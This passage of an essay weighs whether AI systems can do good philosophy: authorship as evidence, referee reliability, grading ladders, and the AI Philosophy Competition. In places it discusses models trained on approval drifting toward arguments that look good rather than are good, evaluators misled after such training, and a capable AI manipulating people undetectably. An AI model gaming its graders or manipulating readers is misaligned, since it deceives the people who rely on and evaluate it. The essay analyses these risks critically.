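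This argument seems right about careless approval. It also fits Hazra and colleagues' study, in which editors had unwarranted extra confidence in abstracts that had started as AI text. But authors could check more actively, for example by writing down the premise in their own words before reading the model's version. Schwitzgebel says he isn't calling for philosophers to reject all use of language models.

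Schwitzgebel accepts the obvious objection that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. He compares the case to a paper by an unknown author on an obscure blog, which might be as good as one by a famous philosopher in a leading journal. But readers who are still deciding whether to spend an afternoon on an argument can't rely on its soundness, because they don't yet know whether it is sound. The objection helps only after they have checked the argument, as when someone who has followed the four steps about the married bachelor can ignore the fact that a computer found the contradiction in Gödel's axioms.

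Readers also want more than soundness. In the comments, the philosopher and journal editor Kenny Easwaran recalls talking to someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of open problems, but only about ten seemed worth reading. This is hearsay, but if it is roughly right, even a correct proof of a new result can be so badly written that an expert sees little point in reading it.

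Dale Miller, another philosopher, raised a more interesting objection. He accepts that human authorship is useful evidence about a paper one finds online, but he thinks publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that the author hardly matters. A commenter calling himself "Grumpy Logician" replied that published papers vary a great deal, even in top journals, and that authors have usually thought about their topic far more than the referees have.

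An invented example may help decide between them. A journal receives 1,000 papers by people, 200 of them good, and 1,000 by language models, 20 of them good. Its referees accept 30% of good papers and 3% of bad ones, whoever wrote them.

| Invented example | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 60 | 24 | 71% |
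| Written by language models | 6 | 29 | 17% |

Publication raises the odds that a paper is good tenfold in both groups, but the author still matters a good deal. If referees accepted good papers a hundred times as often as bad ones, the shares of good papers would be 96% and 67%. Miller is right that better refereeing makes authorship less important, but for authorship to matter little, the refereeing would have to be very good or the two groups of submissions similar in quality to begin with. The example also assumes that referees judge both groups equally well. If models are better than people at making a weak paper look strong, acceptance is weaker evidence that their papers are good.

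### What editors have seen so far

In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, Easwaran says he has suspected about a dozen submissions of being largely AI-written, and only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Some set up a formalism but never used it, or announced an argument but never gave it. About half argued that AI systems can't know things or testify to them. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who referees and edits, has mostly seen papers that go on for pages with very little content. Neither would reject a good paper because a model wrote it.

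These editors evidently weren't fooled by smooth prose. But they can only report on the papers they recognised as AI-written, and an AI-written paper that makes a clear point and argues for it is less likely to arouse suspicion. Easwaran thinks a person almost certainly did the thinking behind any such paper. He may be right, but he would have the same impression if a model had produced some of these papers entirely by itself.

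Editors and referees don't always agree on whether a model wrote a paper. One referee wrote to Daily Nous that after twenty minutes with a submission they were completely convinced a model had written most of it, but the editor was less sure. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel that experts' choice of words is valuable, but he opposes making human authorship a condition of publication because there is no public way to verify it. Editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own sense of what human writing sounds like. He expects this to favour well-known authors and harm people who write in a second language.

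Knowing that models write philosophy may also change how people read difficult passages. A philosopher who comments on Daily Nous as "Meme" gave the model Claude some half-written papers to continue, and occasionally couldn't follow its reasoning. Meme would have assumed that a human author's passage made sense and worked at it, but wasn't confident that the effort would pay off with Claude. Another commenter reported the same experience.

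This fits Schwarz's account, on which what readers conclude from difficulty depends on how they explain it. The new explanation is reasonable, but it changes which arguments readers examine. A reader who gives up on hard passages will miss any good reasoning in them, and will also miss any faults in the easy passages they go along with.

### Recognising better philosophy than one can write

This would matter less if readers were good at recognising philosophy better than their own. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog claims that people generally are. He says it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy as well as Parfit.

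He proposes to build on this by having human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and having developers modify the systems to earn better grades. If the philosophers can recognise work somewhat better than their own, the result is a system that is somewhat better than they are. That system then grades the next one, and so on. The graders should assess competence rather than agreement, so a philosopher who rejects utilitarianism could still give a high grade to a defence of it.

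The Parfit example is weaker than it looks, because most people who read Parfit already know that other philosophers admire him. A fairer test would remove his name and mix his pages with a clever imitation. Even Bentham's Bulldog and Lowe, who both know a lot of philosophy, disagree about current systems. Bentham's Bulldog places today's models somewhere between most undergraduates and PhD students, while Lowe thought in 2024 that a much older model could easily get a PhD.

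Experiments on other subjects give the claim a little support. The people who judged DeepSeek R1's exam answers recognised right ones slightly better than chance, though they mostly couldn't have produced them. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators did worse than chance once a model had been trained on a prediction of such judgments. The ladder would similarly use people's grades to train the system they are grading.

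In the Daily Nous discussion about refereeing, Daniel Groll says he thinks we can appreciate philosophy largely because we do it. He worries that philosophers who leave the writing to AI systems may gradually become worse at judging what the systems write. Another commenter replied that people can appreciate a painting without being able to paint. But viewers lose little by being wrong about a painting, and grading an argument requires noticing a missing step or thinking of a counterexample, which are part of doing philosophy. Alshanetsky adds that where answers can't be checked mechanically, judging one means comparing it with real alternatives. If the alternatives also come from AI systems, the judge depends on those systems for both the answer and what it is compared with.

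Even a small bias in the grades would matter, because the ladder uses them repeatedly. Suppose that an essay's grade is the sum of its quality and its appeal, meaning anything that raises the grade without improving the argument. If the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, an essay that scores 10 points above average will typically be 5 points above average in quality and 5 in appeal. Suppose also that the developers go through three rounds, each raising grades by 10 points in this way, and that each new grader has the same bias as the last. The final system's essays would then score 30 points higher than the first system's, but only 15 of those points would reflect better quality.

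That would still be an improvement, and Bentham's Bulldog could fairly say that the ladder works. But if appeal is easier to increase than quality, as it was once polishing took little effort, more of the gain will be in appeal, and the grades alone wouldn't show how much.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests comparing several systems and trusting them where they converge. This is useful if their errors are independent, but systems that learned from the same books and from graders with the same tastes could converge on a mistake. He also admits that the best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might be equally competent, in which case grades could not be used to choose between them, and that at some level recognising good work might no longer be easier than producing it. He puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build systems that find the right answers to important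 moral questions.

His essay also describes a proposal by Carl Shulman that relies less on anyone's taste in philosophy. Developers would train many systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would then put the philosophical questions to the systems that did best in mathematics, science and forecasting. This replaces graders' impressions with results, at least in subjects where answers can be checked. It works only if the habits that lead to truth in forecasting also do so in ethics. As Bentham's Bulldog says, a system might reason perfectly from the wrong moral intuitions, and testing its forecasts would not reveal the error.

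A few philosophical claims can be checked directly. Matthew Braham points out on Daily Nous that philosophers sometimes show that two principles are equivalent, or that a position collapses into the one it was meant to avoid. The discovery that Gödel's axioms imply modal collapse is one such result. Patrick Lin answers that philosophical claims beyond logic usually have no such test. Both are right, which suggests starting to trust AI systems on the claims that can be checked. A reader can accept a model's proof that two principles conflict once she has checked it, then decide for herself which principle to give up.

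### Looking better and being better

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, has worried for years that AI systems will be worse at philosophy than at other things. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares this to the trouble image generators had with hands, which at the time they often drew with four or six fingers. Hands took up little of the training data, and most of the pictures showed them small or partly hidden. Good philosophy is also scarce in the training data, and it is mixed in with a lot of unhelpful text that people call philosophy.

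Image generators' trouble with hands was bound to be fixed, because developers could count fingers to see at once whether a change had helped, and they could always photograph more hands. Wei Dai argues that in philosophy it is hard to produce more good examples, nobody has an explicit account of what makes them good, and it is hard to tell whether AI systems are improving.

He expects the danger to grow as the systems seem to get better. When he wrote, almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy, so their mistakes did little harm. If the systems came to look much better while improving only a little, far more people would trust them, and it would be hard to persuade those people to stop. A model might even learn to do good philosophy from its training data and then lose that ability when trained for users' approval, which rewards arguments that look good to them.

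The three rounds of grading show how this could happen without deception. It needn't be a disaster, though, since the last system really was better than the first. Whether Wei Dai is right depends on how fast appeal grows compared with quality. With computer programs, one can at least run further tests, but I don't know of a good way to measure this in philosophy.

Wei Dai's suggested remedy is to train a copy of a model purely to persuade people, work out how its internal settings differ from the original's, and adjust the original in the opposite direction. The hope is that this would remove tricks and leave the reasoning. It might also remove what makes good arguments persuasive, such as clear examples and a sensible order, because a model trained only to persuade would learn those too.

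Philosophers also disagree about what good work is. In the comments on his post, a former philosophy student imagines that an analytic philosopher would say a text in the style of Jacques Derrida was hardly philosophy at all, and that a phenomenologist would say the same about a piece of analytic philosophy. If philosophers from one tradition supplied all the grades at the bottom of the ladder, every later system would probably inherit their standards. Wei Dai's plan is to first work out what each tradition is doing, but he concedes that developers may follow their own taste if there isn't time.

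### Capable of good philosophy, and disposed to do it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes the capability to do philosophy as people would want it done from the disposition to do it that way. An AI system would need both. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability eventually, but a system could know exactly how a careful philosopher would treat a question and still answer differently because its training had rewarded something else.

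Carlsmith uses "philosophy" mainly to mean extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For instance, people might ask whether their moral views allow medical experiments on pigs. He doubts that there is always a single correct way to extend such views, and the extension we would want may depend on how human beings happen to reason. He therefore writes about "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy, and accepts that different people might want different extensions.

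If he is right, what readers would endorse after careful reflection is part of the standard an argument has to meet, and not only a sign of whether it meets that standard, as it is in mathematics. First impressions can still mislead, since a reader may be delighted by an argument and reject it a week later when she thinks of Locke's man in the locked room. And if the system that wrote the argument also chose the cases she reflects on, what she ends up endorsing may reflect its choices more than her values.

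Carlsmith considers manipulation the most worrying example. A very capable system would have to decide which ways of influencing people count as manipulation, including in cases that people can't understand. If its judgment differed from ours, it could persuade us in ways we would object to if we understood them, and we might find nothing wrong. He thinks such systems have to get this right early, because people will rely on them while working on the remaining problems.

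However, he doesn't think everything depends on philosophy. Classifying killing everyone as bad behaviour takes no subtle analysis, people often get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe, and a well-behaved system that is unsure could ask. These are good points against the idea that people must solve philosophy before building advanced AI. But asking helps only when the system recognises that a question is open and the people it asks can judge its explanation of the choice.

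Carlsmith's view of evaluation is close to Wei Dai's. Philosophical claims, like predictions about the distant future, are hard to check. But one can test a forecaster on next month's events, and philosophy, especially ethics, has no equivalent test. Philosophers sometimes reach a consensus, but that doesn't show that they are right.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

Philosophers will soon have a public collection of AI-written work to examine. Goodsell and Thornley have organised what they call the first AI Philosophy Competition, with funding from Forethought. Entrants may submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI systems must write most of the text, with some human guidance, and entrants must explain their method in a report. The organisers will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

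The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Herman Cappelen, as well as Easwaran and Greco. First prize is $3,000, second $2,000 and third $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among creative methods.

These judges are about as good at finding faults as any readers could be. If they think an essay makes a real contribution, and other philosophers still think so after trying to refute it, that would be good evidence that people using AI systems can produce such work. The reports may also show how they did it. One commenter on the announcement predicts that the winning methods will mostly patch weaknesses that AI companies would soon have fixed anyway.

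In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), the philosopher Brian Leiter calls the competition's judges good but says they lean towards technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. He jokes that universities could stop hiring formal epistemologists if the judges decided that AI-assisted formal epistemology was as good as the real thing. A win for an essay in that field would be little evidence of how models handle a question like responsibility, where less of the work is formal.

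The competition can't show how good AI philosophy usually is, because entrants can generate hundreds of essays and submit the three they like best, and the judges then pick from those. The winner could be brilliant even if nearly all AI-written philosophy were poor. Each stage of selection also favours essays that impress readers. An essay that wins partly on appeal will tend to look worse later, as the AI-generated research ideas did when Si and colleagues had people carry them out.

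Disappointing entries would also be hard to interpret. The systems may not be capable of better, or few skilled people may have wanted to spend a month on prompts for $3,000. The judges also know that AI systems wrote most of each essay, and Meincke and colleagues found that people chose a model's advice less often when they knew its source.

The judges' verdicts also won't show how often they miss a flaw. To measure that, the organisers could slip in some essays whose faults they already know, along with a few by human philosophers, and see how the judges rank them. After January, philosophers can also test the judges by publishing objections to the winning essays. If somebody finds a fatal gap in one, it will be worth asking how many judges had noticed it.
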